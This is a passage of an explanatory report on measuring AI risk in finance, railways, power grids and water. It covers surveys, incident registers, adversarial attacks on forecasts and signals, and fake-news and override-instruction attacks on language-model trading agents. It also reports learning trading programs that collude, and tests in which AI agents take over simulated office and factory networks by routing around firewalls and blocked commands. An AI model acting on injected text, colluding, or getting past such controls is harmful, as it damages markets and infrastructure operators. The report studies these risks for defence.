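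Firms also rely heavily on a few suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms named, and the three largest providers of models accessed over the internet accounted for 54%. Firms described many of the cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. The Treasury has designated the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties.

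A share of relationships is a crude measure of dependence. A bank that runs 500 systems on one cloud and a test project on another has two relationships, which presumably count equally. The figures can also hide shared suppliers further down the chain. If three insurers buy claims software from three vendors that all send their text to the same language model, the insurers appear to have three suppliers, but an outage at the model provider would affect all of them. For this reason, Thapa and colleagues include data sources, model weights, cloud providers and update channels in the AI supply chain.

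Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they developed internally, but only 24% had it for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor. Only around half of the full-survey respondents reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. A firm that doesn't monitor a model after deployment may not know how often it fails, so asking the firm would not produce a reliable failure rate either.

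The survey did ask about perceived risk. About 40% of respondents rated critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one over the next one to three years. For AI-related cyber threats exploited at scale, the figures were 57% and 80%. These answers show what the firms worry about, but not whether they have had any failures.

### Why surveys of the same sector disagree

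Other surveys of finance give very different figures, mostly because they sampled different firms. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a general business survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, and compares this with the regulators' figure of about 75%. A simple count of firms gives a two-person estate agency the same weight as a national bank, and the plan notes that, across the economy, larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

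At the other extreme, Finastra, which sells software to financial institutions, surveyed more than 1,500 senior executives at large firms in 11 regions, and only 2% said they used no AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*. Finastra also found that 71% were "running or piloting" AI for risk management and fraud detection. That wording covers both a model that screens live payments and one that an analyst is trying out on last year's data.

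| Figure reported by | Respondents | Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* | UK finance and real estate firms | Early 2025 | Have adopted AI | 21% |
| Finextra | 118 UK financial firms | 2024 | Use AI | 75% |
| DIGIT | 196 UK financial firms | 2026 | Use AI | 86% |
| Computer Weekly | Over 1,500 executives at large firms worldwide | 2026 edition | Use no AI | 2% |

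Differing definitions of "autonomy" cause a bigger discrepancy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, against 2% with broad autonomy in the regulators' survey. The Alliance was probably counting agents that can do anything at all without asking, which is closer to what the regulators' 46% measures. Both numbers are correct, but either one alone would badly mislead a reader.

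Worldwide figures are more limited. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a global survey in which more than half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), drew on 628 financial institutions, vendors and authorities in 151 jurisdictions. Its geographical coverage is excellent, but an average of about four respondents per jurisdiction, some of them vendors or regulators, is too few to support an estimate for most individual countries.

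Financial authorities are at an "early stage" in tracking the risks of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The article summarises *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report to the G20 by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. Dependence on third parties and similar behaviour across markets are among the risks that authorities find particularly hard to monitor. A Financial Stability Board press release (2025) lists direct and proxy indicators to help with monitoring. A direct indicator might be the number of models a bank runs, and a proxy might be spending on cloud services.

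Oezcan (2025), a member of the Board's secretariat, described the increase in adoption as "not yet transformational" in a presentation that November. The regulators' figures for British firms don't obviously contradict this, since it is possible for most firms to use AI while few depend on it for their main business.

### Energy, water and railways

The energy and water sectors are harder to measure. The 2024 review by Crichton and colleagues covered both, as well as finance, in the United States, but because of its age it is more useful as a description of the problem than as a current count.

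The US Department of Homeland Security had collected more than 150 uses of AI across 16 infrastructure sectors, but it had grouped them into ten categories without specifying the individual uses. The Department of Energy discussed AI that could help control energy infrastructure but did not always make clear whether it meant language models or older predictive models. The Environmental Protection Agency's material on water was dated and had little detail, so Crichton and colleagues turned to academic reviews. Many of the uses they found there existed only in laboratories or other controlled settings, including an irrigation system that researchers had developed with real-world data but never tested in a field.

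The researchers' sources contained no current or near-term example of AI in the water sector's operational technology. Across operational technology as a whole, they found limited use of traditional AI, such as helping staff monitor the state of their infrastructure. They attributed the slow uptake partly to fear of causing errors in critical equipment. Using AI to control energy infrastructure in real time, with people kept in the loop, was still under consideration. The researchers couldn't establish how many of the thousands of organisations in the three sectors used AI, or for what.

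AI for cybersecurity is much older and more common than AI in operational technology. Some organisations have used it to scan security logs for anomalies since the 1990s. A water company could truthfully report in a survey that it uses AI because of its email filter, even if its pumps ran entirely on hand-written rules. A useful survey of infrastructure would have to ask about office IT and operational technology separately.

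The examples from Network Rail and LNER show that railways use AI to inspect track and overhead wires in everyday service, but not what share of the network it covers or how often it is the only inspection. An operator's announcement is good evidence that a system exists, but it is a poor guide to how common such systems are, because railways that don't use AI rarely say so.

Any survey of managers will miss some AI use. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for systems that staff use without approval or documentation. A maintenance engineer might paste an alarm log into a public chatbot and follow its advice. Her employer, unaware of this, would report that it had no language models in maintenance.

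### How a failure gets into a register

Two public registers collect reports of AI failures from every sector. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on reports that anyone can submit, usually as links to news articles. Editors check whether each report describes an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. If it does, they add it to an existing incident or open a new one, so twenty articles about one crash should count as one incident.

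The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on automation for its AI Incidents Monitor. Software scans news worldwide, selects articles that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and groups those about the same event. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to harm, such as disruption to the operation of critical infrastructure, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so.

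The number of these cases that concern infrastructure or public services depends on how those categories are defined. A self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian is a transport case but hardly an infrastructure one. A model that wrongly flags benefit claims is clearly a public-service failure, yet many lists of critical sectors leave out benefits offices. When a criminal clones a voice to deceive a bank's customer, the case involves a bank but none of the bank's own AI. Counting all three kinds of case would give a much larger total than counting only failures inside operational technology, so a total means very little without a statement of what it includes.

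### Why the count is not a failure rate

The number of cases in a register is roughly N × f × p, but the register does not show these three factors separately. N is the number of AI systems in use, f is the average number of failures per system per year, and p is the share of failures that reach the register.

Suppose banks run 10,000 AI systems that each fail once every ten years on average, and 1% of the failures reach the register. The register would then receive ten banking cases a year. Suppose also that railways run 100 systems that each fail once a year on average, and 2% of those failures reach the register, which adds two railway cases a year. The register would contain five times as many banking failures as railway failures, although each railway system fails ten times as often as each banking system.

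Trends are just as hard to interpret, because the number of incidents can rise even as the technology becomes more reliable. If the number of systems doubles while each one becomes 25% less likely to fail, incidents still rise by 50%.

The reported share, p, probably varies greatly between kinds of failure. A customer who gets an absurd answer from a chatbot can send a screenshot to a journalist. But when an inspection model misses a crack and the rail later breaks, the event looks like any other broken rail unless somebody rechecks the photographs. The fraud model in the earlier example produced 9,990 false alarms per million payments, none of which would make the news by itself. Operators may also keep quiet because publicity can bring lawsuits or show an attacker where to look.

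Even an operator willing to share may not know what to report. Crichton and colleagues found in 2024 that infrastructure sectors had well-established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but no equivalent for AI. Workshop participants wanted clarity on what counts as an AI incident and how serious one must be before they should report it.

Registers can also include too much. They accept allegations, and journalists sometimes call an ordinary program AI because it makes automated decisions. The OECD's automated sorting has the same base-rate problem as fraud screening, because real incidents are rare among the articles it scans. These errors raise the count while unreported incidents lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

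Better reporting would also raise the count. Legal 500 reports that the FCA intends its rules on major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. If firms comply, recorded failures in British finance could jump without any system having become worse, so the first few years of figures will reflect changes in reporting more than changes in reliability.

### How large the exposure is now

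Nearly all the British financial firms that answered the regulators are exposed to wrong advice from AI, and nearly half of those in the full survey have agents that carry out actions. Few firms appear to give AI direct control over payments or trades. The number of customers affected is much less certain. The two firms with broadly autonomous agents might have a few hundred clients between them if they are small investment firms, or millions if they are among the country's largest banks.

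The evidence for energy and railways supports only the claim that some operators use AI, mostly for monitoring and forecasting. It gives no usable estimate of the share of control rooms or track that depends on AI, and there is no such estimate for water or benefit claims either. Exposure in these sectors is therefore unknown and may not be small. None of the surveys or registers can be used to calculate a failure rate for any sector, including finance.

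## Laboratory tests of AI for railways, grids and finance

Laboratory researchers can calculate error rates that surveys and incident registers can't provide, because they know how many inputs a model received and what the right answers were. They can also change one condition at a time, such as the weather in a picture, and measure the effect. But the results apply only to the conditions they chose. Experiments on attacks usually begin with the false input already in the model, and many end at the model's output, before any other protection could act.

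Suppose a false input fools a model in 60% of tests. If an attacker can get such an input to the model in one attempt out of ten, and other protections stop nine out of ten wrong outputs, only 0.6% of attempts cause harm. Most experiments measure how often the model is fooled but provide little information about how often attackers can reach it or how well the other protections work.

### Railway cameras in good and bad conditions

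To measure how much a disturbance harms a camera model's performance, researchers need to know how well the model does on ordinary images. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) provide such a baseline in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*. They assembled 2,500 images from the driver's point of view and split them by location, so that the test images showed places absent from the training images. They compared five versions of three detectors on 500 test images. The best detector was DINO-DETR, which they tested both with its original training on everyday photographs and after further training on railway images.

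Their measure is average precision. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right, and average precision is roughly the average of that share as the detector accepts less confident boxes to find more objects. A perfect detector scores 100, but a score of 71 for people doesn't mean that the detector finds 71% of them.

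| Object | DINO-DETR, everyday training | DINO-DETR, after railway training |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |

Training on railway images helped even with people, who look much the same beside a track as elsewhere. Bätz and colleagues think this is probably because railway scenes look different from the photographs in standard collections. If so, this is distribution shift without unusual weather or an attacker.

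The detectors did worst on objects that were small or partly hidden. On a stricter measure averaged over all seven kinds of object, the best detector scored 39.6 on easy cases and 20.8 on hard ones. Small objects matter on a railway because trains need a long distance to stop. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.9 m/s² needs about 1.1 km. At that distance, a person is about seven pixels tall in a picture that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees. A longer lens would help but cover less of the surroundings.

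A separate test measured how well a model called DeepLabV3+ found low plants near the track. Trained on an older collection of railway images, the model scored 41.4 out of 100 across whole images but 0.1 between the rails, a failure that could not be seen from the whole-image score alone. The people who labelled the older collection had generally marked plants on the track as track, so the model had learned to do the same. Training on the new images raised the score between the rails to 39.9, although only 65 test images were suitable for this comparison.

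Bad weather makes detection harder, but it is difficult to say by how much. *From Point Clouds to Predictive Maintenance*, a review of railway monitoring, cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that rain, snow and fog reduced the accuracy of camera detection by 31.1% to 60.4%. If the same reduction applied to the share of people found, a detector that found 90 out of 100 people in clear weather would find 36 to 62 in bad weather. Adding lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may not solve the problem, because *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes both cameras and lidar as highly susceptible to weather.

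Much of this research uses simulated weather. A fair comparison needs the same railway scene with and without snow, and *WeatherClean* explains that such pairs are extremely hard to obtain. *Robustness evaluation of rail track detection models* (2025) also uses simulated rain, snow and fog. Simulation isolates the effect of the weather well, but adding noise to a clear picture may not reproduce the way real snow covers the rails and sticks to the lens.

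### Unfamiliar objects and altered signals

Intrusions, such as a cow on the track, are rare in daily operation, and *High-Speed Railway Intruding Object Image Generating with Generative Adversarial Networks* reports that railways do not permit experiments on high-speed lines in service. To test whether a camera model notices obstacles, researchers therefore often paste them into photographs.

*Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) describes a test set of 7,142 images made by pasting objects from a general photograph collection into railway images. The aim was to flag anything that doesn't belong on the track, without developers having to list every possible obstacle. The researchers smoothed the edges of the pasted objects, corrected their brightness and added blur. Even so, a pasted cow may lack a realistic shadow, and a model could respond to traces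 of editing that a real cow wouldn't have.

Detectors that rely on a fixed list of objects may miss objects that are not on it. *An Intelligent Obstacle Detection Method for Rail Transit Scenarios* acknowledges that its training data cover three kinds of foreign object, with no animals or falling rocks. A high score on those three kinds is therefore little evidence that the detector would spot a fallen rock. The paper also acknowledges that the detector has had no long-term trial on a real railway.

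Researchers have also tested AI on deliberately altered images. *Enhancing adversarial robustness in rail detection* reports that a combination of defences improved the accuracy of an attacked track model by 62.1%. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the model's accuracy without the defences must have been 62% or lower, presumably because of the attack. The paper also notes a lack of attack and defence tests on real track-defect data.

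The nearest physical test used road traffic lights. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) showed that printed patches placed under the lights could make a detector label red as green. They demonstrated attacks in a laboratory, with a portable light of the kind used at roadworks, and outdoors, with fixed lights in a test area. This is much stronger evidence than an edited photograph because the patches still worked when captured by a real camera.

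An attacker would have to reach a railway signal to put a similar patch on it. Covering the lamp would normally stop the train, because drivers on many railways must treat an unlit signal as a stop signal. A patch that makes a camera model read red as green could instead lead the train to run past the signal. However, many main lines have train protection equipment that applies the brakes at a red signal regardless of the model's output. The road experiment had no equivalent.

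### One real alarm in a hundred

Obstacle detection has a worse base-rate problem than fraud screening because real obstacles are rarer than fraud. Suppose ten of a railway's 1,000,000 train runs meet a real obstacle, and its detector catches 99% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other runs. The detector gives about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

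| False alarms, as a share of runs | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

A driver who makes 800 runs a year would get a false alarm about every 15 months. Over a 40-year career, that is 32 false alarms and, on average, 0.3 real ones. Most drivers would retire without seeing a real alarm. They would have good reason to look for themselves before braking hard, which could add several hundred metres to the stopping distance when an alarm was real.

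The railway could make the train brake automatically, but every false alarm would then stop a train. With 20,000 runs a day, there would be 20 such stops a day. At 15 minutes each, they would cause five hours of delay, not counting delays to the trains behind. Hard braking can also injure standing passengers. A hundred unnecessary stops per real obstacle may still be justified if the obstacle is a person and the train can stop in time, but they would noticeably disrupt the timetable.

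A false alarm rate of 0.1% per run is also hard to achieve. A camera that takes ten images a second records 36,000 in an hour-long run, so the detector can raise only one false alarm in about 36 million images. By the formula for failure-free testing, a railway would need 3,000 such runs without a false alarm, or 108 million images, to be 95% confident of meeting the target. The 500 test images in RAIL-BENCH are useful for comparing detectors, but they are far too few to show whether a detector meets this target. Older methods that compared successive images often had high false alarm rates in noisy conditions, according to *RailVQA* (2026).

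### False temperatures in a demand forecast

Someone could distort an electricity forecast through an outside weather service, without the visit to the track that tampering with a railway signal requires. Chen, Tan and Zhang believed their 2019 paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, was the first to evaluate this danger. They trained three kinds of neural network on hourly Swiss demand and on weather forecasts for the country's main cities, then altered the temperatures by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C).

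| Forecasting model | Average error, true temperatures | Attacker with past data | Attacker who can query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

For a demand of 8,000 megawatts, an error of 1.6% is about 130 megawatts and an error of 12% is 960. Neither attacker needed to see inside the model. The first had the historical data that the operator used for training, which is a generous assumption, and Chen and colleagues say that less data or different data could weaken the attack. The second could repeatedly request forecasts from the model, which is plausible if a company sells forecasts as a service but less so if the model runs inside a control room.

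The researchers fed the forecasts into a simulated power system with seven generators. The simulated operator used them to decide a day ahead which generators to run, with a reserve of 3%. If those generators couldn't meet the real demand, the operator cut off some customers (load shedding). With falsely low forecasts, this happened on 27% to 31% of days in a ten-week test. The seven generators had a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts, more than enough for demand that normally peaked at about 9,500, but there were shortages because the operator had left some of them switched off.

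These figures probably overstate the danger to a real grid. When demand rose above the forecast, the simulated operator could not start another generator during the day or buy power from a neighbouring country. A real control room could often do both. However, the simulation left out the limits of individual power lines, which could increase the danger. In the simulation, the scheduled generators could not change output fast enough on 86% to 90% of days, but the published table has no figure for days with true forecasts, so it isn't clear how much of this the attack caused.

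Temperature forecasts are often wrong by two degrees without any attacker, yet customers don't lose power every fourth day. Natural errors partly cancel out, while an attacker chooses errors that all push the power forecast the same way, as in the earlier example of a million slightly altered pixels. False temperatures would also mislead a hand-written formula, but an engineer could calculate by how much. If the formula added 50 megawatts per degree Celsius, a change of 2.2 degrees would move the forecast by 110 megawatts. With a neural network, the engineer has to search for the worst case and can't easily be sure of having found it.

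*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) extends the idea to recovery from a blackout. It examines false weather data in the forecasts that operators use when reconnecting customers on a local network. Operators reconnect customers in stages, so if a forecast understates demand, they could reconnect more customers than the network can supply. Demand is already unusual after an outage because many heaters and refrigerators start at once, so operators might not realise that false data had made the forecast wrong.

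Researchers studied false data in power grids before they turned to AI forecasts. Grid operators use a program called a state estimator to estimate the grid's condition from meter readings and check that the readings agree. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation and leave on two lines, 60 on one and 40 on the other. If an attacker raises only the incoming reading, to 110, it no longer matches the total going out. If the attacker also raises the 60 to 70, the readings agree again, so they pass the check even though the resulting estimate is wrong.

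This attack can also defeat ordinary programs that use no machine learning, and it needs more access than the weather attack. Chen and colleagues point out that most earlier studies assumed an attacker who knew the grid's whole configuration and could alter its meters or communications almost at will. An attacker with that much control might have simpler ways to cause a blackout.

### Grid controllers in simulated networks

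People still run power grids from control rooms around the clock, as *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. To find out whether AI could help, the French grid operator RTE set up a contest series called "Learning to Run a Power Network". Contestants train a program to keep a simulated grid working as demand changes and lines fail. They use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in the simulator and adjusts itself according to a reward.

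Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which reroutes power without paying a generator to change its output. But a person can't compare all the possible arrangements across several substations in a few minutes. If each of a substation's 12 connections can join either of two busbars, the metal conductors that link them, that substation alone has up to 2,048 arrangements, and the possibilities multiply with each additional substation.

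According to *RL2Grid* (2025), the simulator limits how much current a line can carry before overheating, how quickly generators can change output and how soon a disconnected line can be reconnected. It also includes maintenance, sudden disconnections and deliberately difficult overloads. This makes the contests more realistic than a test that checks only a model's output, because a bad action can bring down the simulated grid.

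The networks used in laboratory tests can be very small. The experiments in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) use a standard grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators, whereas a national network can have thousands of substations. The researchers had 1,004 simulated scenarios and kept 10% for testing their main methods. This is a sensible check against memorising the training scenarios, but the same simulator produced both groups, so if it misrepresents how a real line behaves in a heatwave, the test scenarios contain the same mistake.

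The best contest entries have moved from pure trial-and-error learning towards methods that also search ahead, testing possible actions in a model of the grid before choosing one. This can catch an action that would soon cause an overload, but it also makes the controller depend on the model during operation, so an unrecorded change to a real substation could lead it to reject a safe action or choose a dangerous one. RTE appears to want AI for advice as well as control, since *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a 2021 contest aimed at a digital assistant for control rooms.

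Researchers have started to give similar tasks to language models. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a group of agents that correct problems such as overloads on standard test networks. After each success, one agent records the starting conditions, the actions that worked and an explanation, and developers can use these records to train the language model further. This method collects examples efficiently but leaves out failed attempts, and those might teach the model what to avoid. Each retraining would also restart the count of failure-free hours.

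### Trading programs that learn to hold back

In finance, a program can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm other people. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with a new asset each period. Several speculators know what the asset is really worth. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its worth, and a market maker, who sets the price after seeing the total orders.

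A simpler market shows why speculators might want to limit their trading. Suppose an asset is worth 10 more than its current price, and each unit bought by either of two speculators raises the price by 1. If the first buys x units and the second buys y, the first makes a profit of (10 − x − y) × x.

| Behaviour | Units bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 each | 11.1 each |
| Both hold back | 2.5 each | 12.5 each |
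| One holds back and the other doesn't | 2.5 and 3.75 | 9.4 and 14.1 |

They earn more if both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more while the other holds back. The price rises by 6.67 when they compete and by only 5 when both hold back, so other investors learn less from it about the asset's real value.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. A program keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and updates it after every trade:

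new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. The program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing.

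They reached this result in two ways. When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored short-term news, the last price showed whether anyone had traded aggressively. The programs mostly avoided aggressive trading, but after a large price movement they all traded aggressively for a while. This punishes a program that trades aggressively for a quick profit, because it then faces full competition.

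When there is a lot of noise, the programs can't tell from the price who traded aggressively, so the punishment stops working. They still learned to hold back, because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose aggressive trading earns 5 on average and cautious trading earns 4, but luck can move the profit from aggressive trading up or down by 20. Let α, the weight given to the newest result, be 0.1, and ignore future profits. A program that correctly values aggressive trading at 5 has bad luck and earns −15. Its new estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−15) = 3, which is less than 4, so it switches to cautious trading. It then rarely trades aggressively again, so the low estimate is rarely corrected. If it has good luck and earns 25, its estimate rises to 7. It keeps trading aggressively, and later results bring the estimate back towards 5.

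A mistake caused by bad luck therefore lasts, unlike one caused by good luck. A single program with this bias would lose money by being too cautious, but when all the programs have it, they all benefit from weaker competition. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In their simulations, markets with more collusion of either kind were less liquid and had less accurate prices.

As with other learned behaviour, an investigator may find no line of code that caused it, because the programmers wrote only the learning rule. Dou and colleagues add that competition authorities mostly look for communication or shared intent, which these programs lack.

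Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement. His objection to the word is reasonable, especially for the learning bias, which involves no punishment and which some earlier researchers wouldn't have called collusion either. But other investors get the same poor prices whatever the cause is called, so the word matters more to a court deciding whether somebody broke the law.

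Whether real trading programs would behave this way is less certain. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, found that some earlier Q-learning results did not hold when noise was added, and suggested that better learning might make collusion harder in some cases. The learning bias in the later simulations partly addresses the concern about noise, but not the one about better learning. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers using deep reinforcement learning also settled on prices above the competitive level, so the effect isn't limited to Q-learning.

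*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a newer pricing algorithm with two simulated firms. The algorithm could reach a collusive result within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations the firms learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. If prices change every second, 50,000 periods take about 14 hours, but if they change every hour, they take almost six years. Both firms faced the same costs, and demand did not vary randomly, which makes learning much easier than in a real market.

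All of these results come from simulated markets. They show that collusion without instructions is possible and how it can happen, but not that it has happened on an exchange.

### False news for language-model traders

Language-model traders read news as well as prices, so anyone who can post online may be able to influence them. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this with about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. The main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model from 2024, to choose whether to buy, sell or hold. An attack counted as successful if adding false text changed the action or the number of shares.

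| Text added to the agent's information | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (150 repeat runs) | 0% |
| Instructions meant to override the agent's own | 14% |
| Vague claims that opinion had turned | 51% |
| Invented market indicators | 65% |
| A single invented news event | 79% |

Across all types, false information changed 62% of decisions, over four times as many as false instructions did. This agent had no tools, and leaving out the instructions to misuse them narrows the gap slightly. Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. The control runs with nothing added are useful because a language model's randomness could otherwise have explained some of the changes.

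The agent responded strongly to signs of credibility. When Wang and Saxena removed a named source or an urgent label from a report that had always worked, its success rate fell to zero, although the claim stayed the same. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy, probably because the real indicators already supported buying.

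More capable models only partly solved the problem. GPT-4o resisted some kinds of false information completely, but invented news events still succeeded 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Stronger models exist as of late 2026 and might do better. But even a stronger model can't determine from the text alone whether a chief executive is under arrest. It would need a way to check, such as a second news source.

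The way researchers present an attack can make a model look safer than it is. One model ignored every false item that carried an explicit warning label, but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared unlabelled among real news. The 46% figure is more relevant because real attackers don't label false items.

It is harder to tell how many of these changes were mistakes. If the chief executive had been arrested, selling would have been sensible, and a human trader with the same two sentences and no time to check might have sold too. The experiment had no group of human traders for comparison. It does show that the agent acts on unverified claims, which is a serious weakness in a system that trades without supervision. The nearest case in ordinary software is a program that trusts a false price feed. A programmer can prevent that by requiring that prices come from the exchange,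 but it is much harder to write a rule for which news to believe.

Other experiments found smaller effects or used a different measure. Wang and Saxena cite one on Bitcoin data in which misinformation refined with the agent's own feedback succeeded 26.67% of the time. In another, hidden changes to a single day's headlines reduced a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. An attack may change a decision without losing any money, so annual return is closer to what an investor would care about.

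The attacker in Wang and Saxena's main tests needed only a public account, but the tests assumed that the agent's news service would pick up the post. The tests also used past market data, so a broker's order limits and an exchange's trading halts could not block any trades. An attack typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. If 1,000 such agents made the same mistake, they would trade about $16 million of shares, which is small for Amazon but could move the price of an obscure company. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that markets can cope with foolish traders whose errors are independent, but may not cope when many use the same model and make the same error.

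A thief using a stolen bank account chooses the amount, time and recipient of each payment, so she can alter those inputs to the bank's fraud model without breaking into the bank's systems. She can't easily change the account's age or its owner's past spending. An experiment that let her alter every input would exaggerate the danger, while one that altered inputs only at random would probably understate it.

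## Tests of AI agents as attackers

AI models were the targets in most of the laboratory attacks described so far, but an AI agent can also be the attacker. Much of the public evidence on how well agents carry out attacks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that often tests new models before their release.

Some of AISI's tests are puzzles called capture the flag, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete puzzles at that level before April 2025. But each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many computers.

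### A 32-step attack on an office network

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker has to complete a chain of steps. In the ranges that AISI used in spring 2026, the model started every attempt with access to the network, so the scores don't measure how well it can break in from outside.

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete all the steps. It records how many steps a model completes within a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 in the seven it didn't finish. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

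Finishing a long chain requires high reliability at each step. If each of 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, a model with a 96.3% chance per step would finish 30% of its attempts, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60%. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but it suggests how a small improvement in a model could double its finishing rate.

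The success rate doubled in May, from three in ten attempts to six. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing an attempt, their totals over ten attempts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is by itself weak evidence of improvement.

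AISI also tests models on shorter cyber tasks, measuring each task's length by how long human experts need to complete it. In February it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates are least certain for the most capable models because only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more.

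### From the office network to the plant

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", is closer to infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

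The newer version finished Cooling Tower half as often as the office test, although Cooling Tower has far fewer steps. These scores don't establish that plants are harder to attack than offices. The April version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, so AISI cautioned that its failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking operational technology. For May, the finishing rate doesn't show which part stopped the other seven attempts. The designers also decide how much work counts as one step, so a test with fewer steps isn't necessarily easier, and a gap of three in ten could again be chance.

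Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested AI models in an isolated laboratory that imitated a factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight attack goals the company set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model took administrative control of the robotic arm and moved it.

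These attacks were not fully autonomous. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a weakness or causing a physical effect. They received the network's boundaries and some general directions, but no engineering documents.

Firewalls, separation between networks and security software delayed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start. The models often found another way. They mostly used functions the equipment already offered, as a skilled engineer could have done more slowly, so fixing software flaws would probably not have stopped many of their actions. Because Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the tests.

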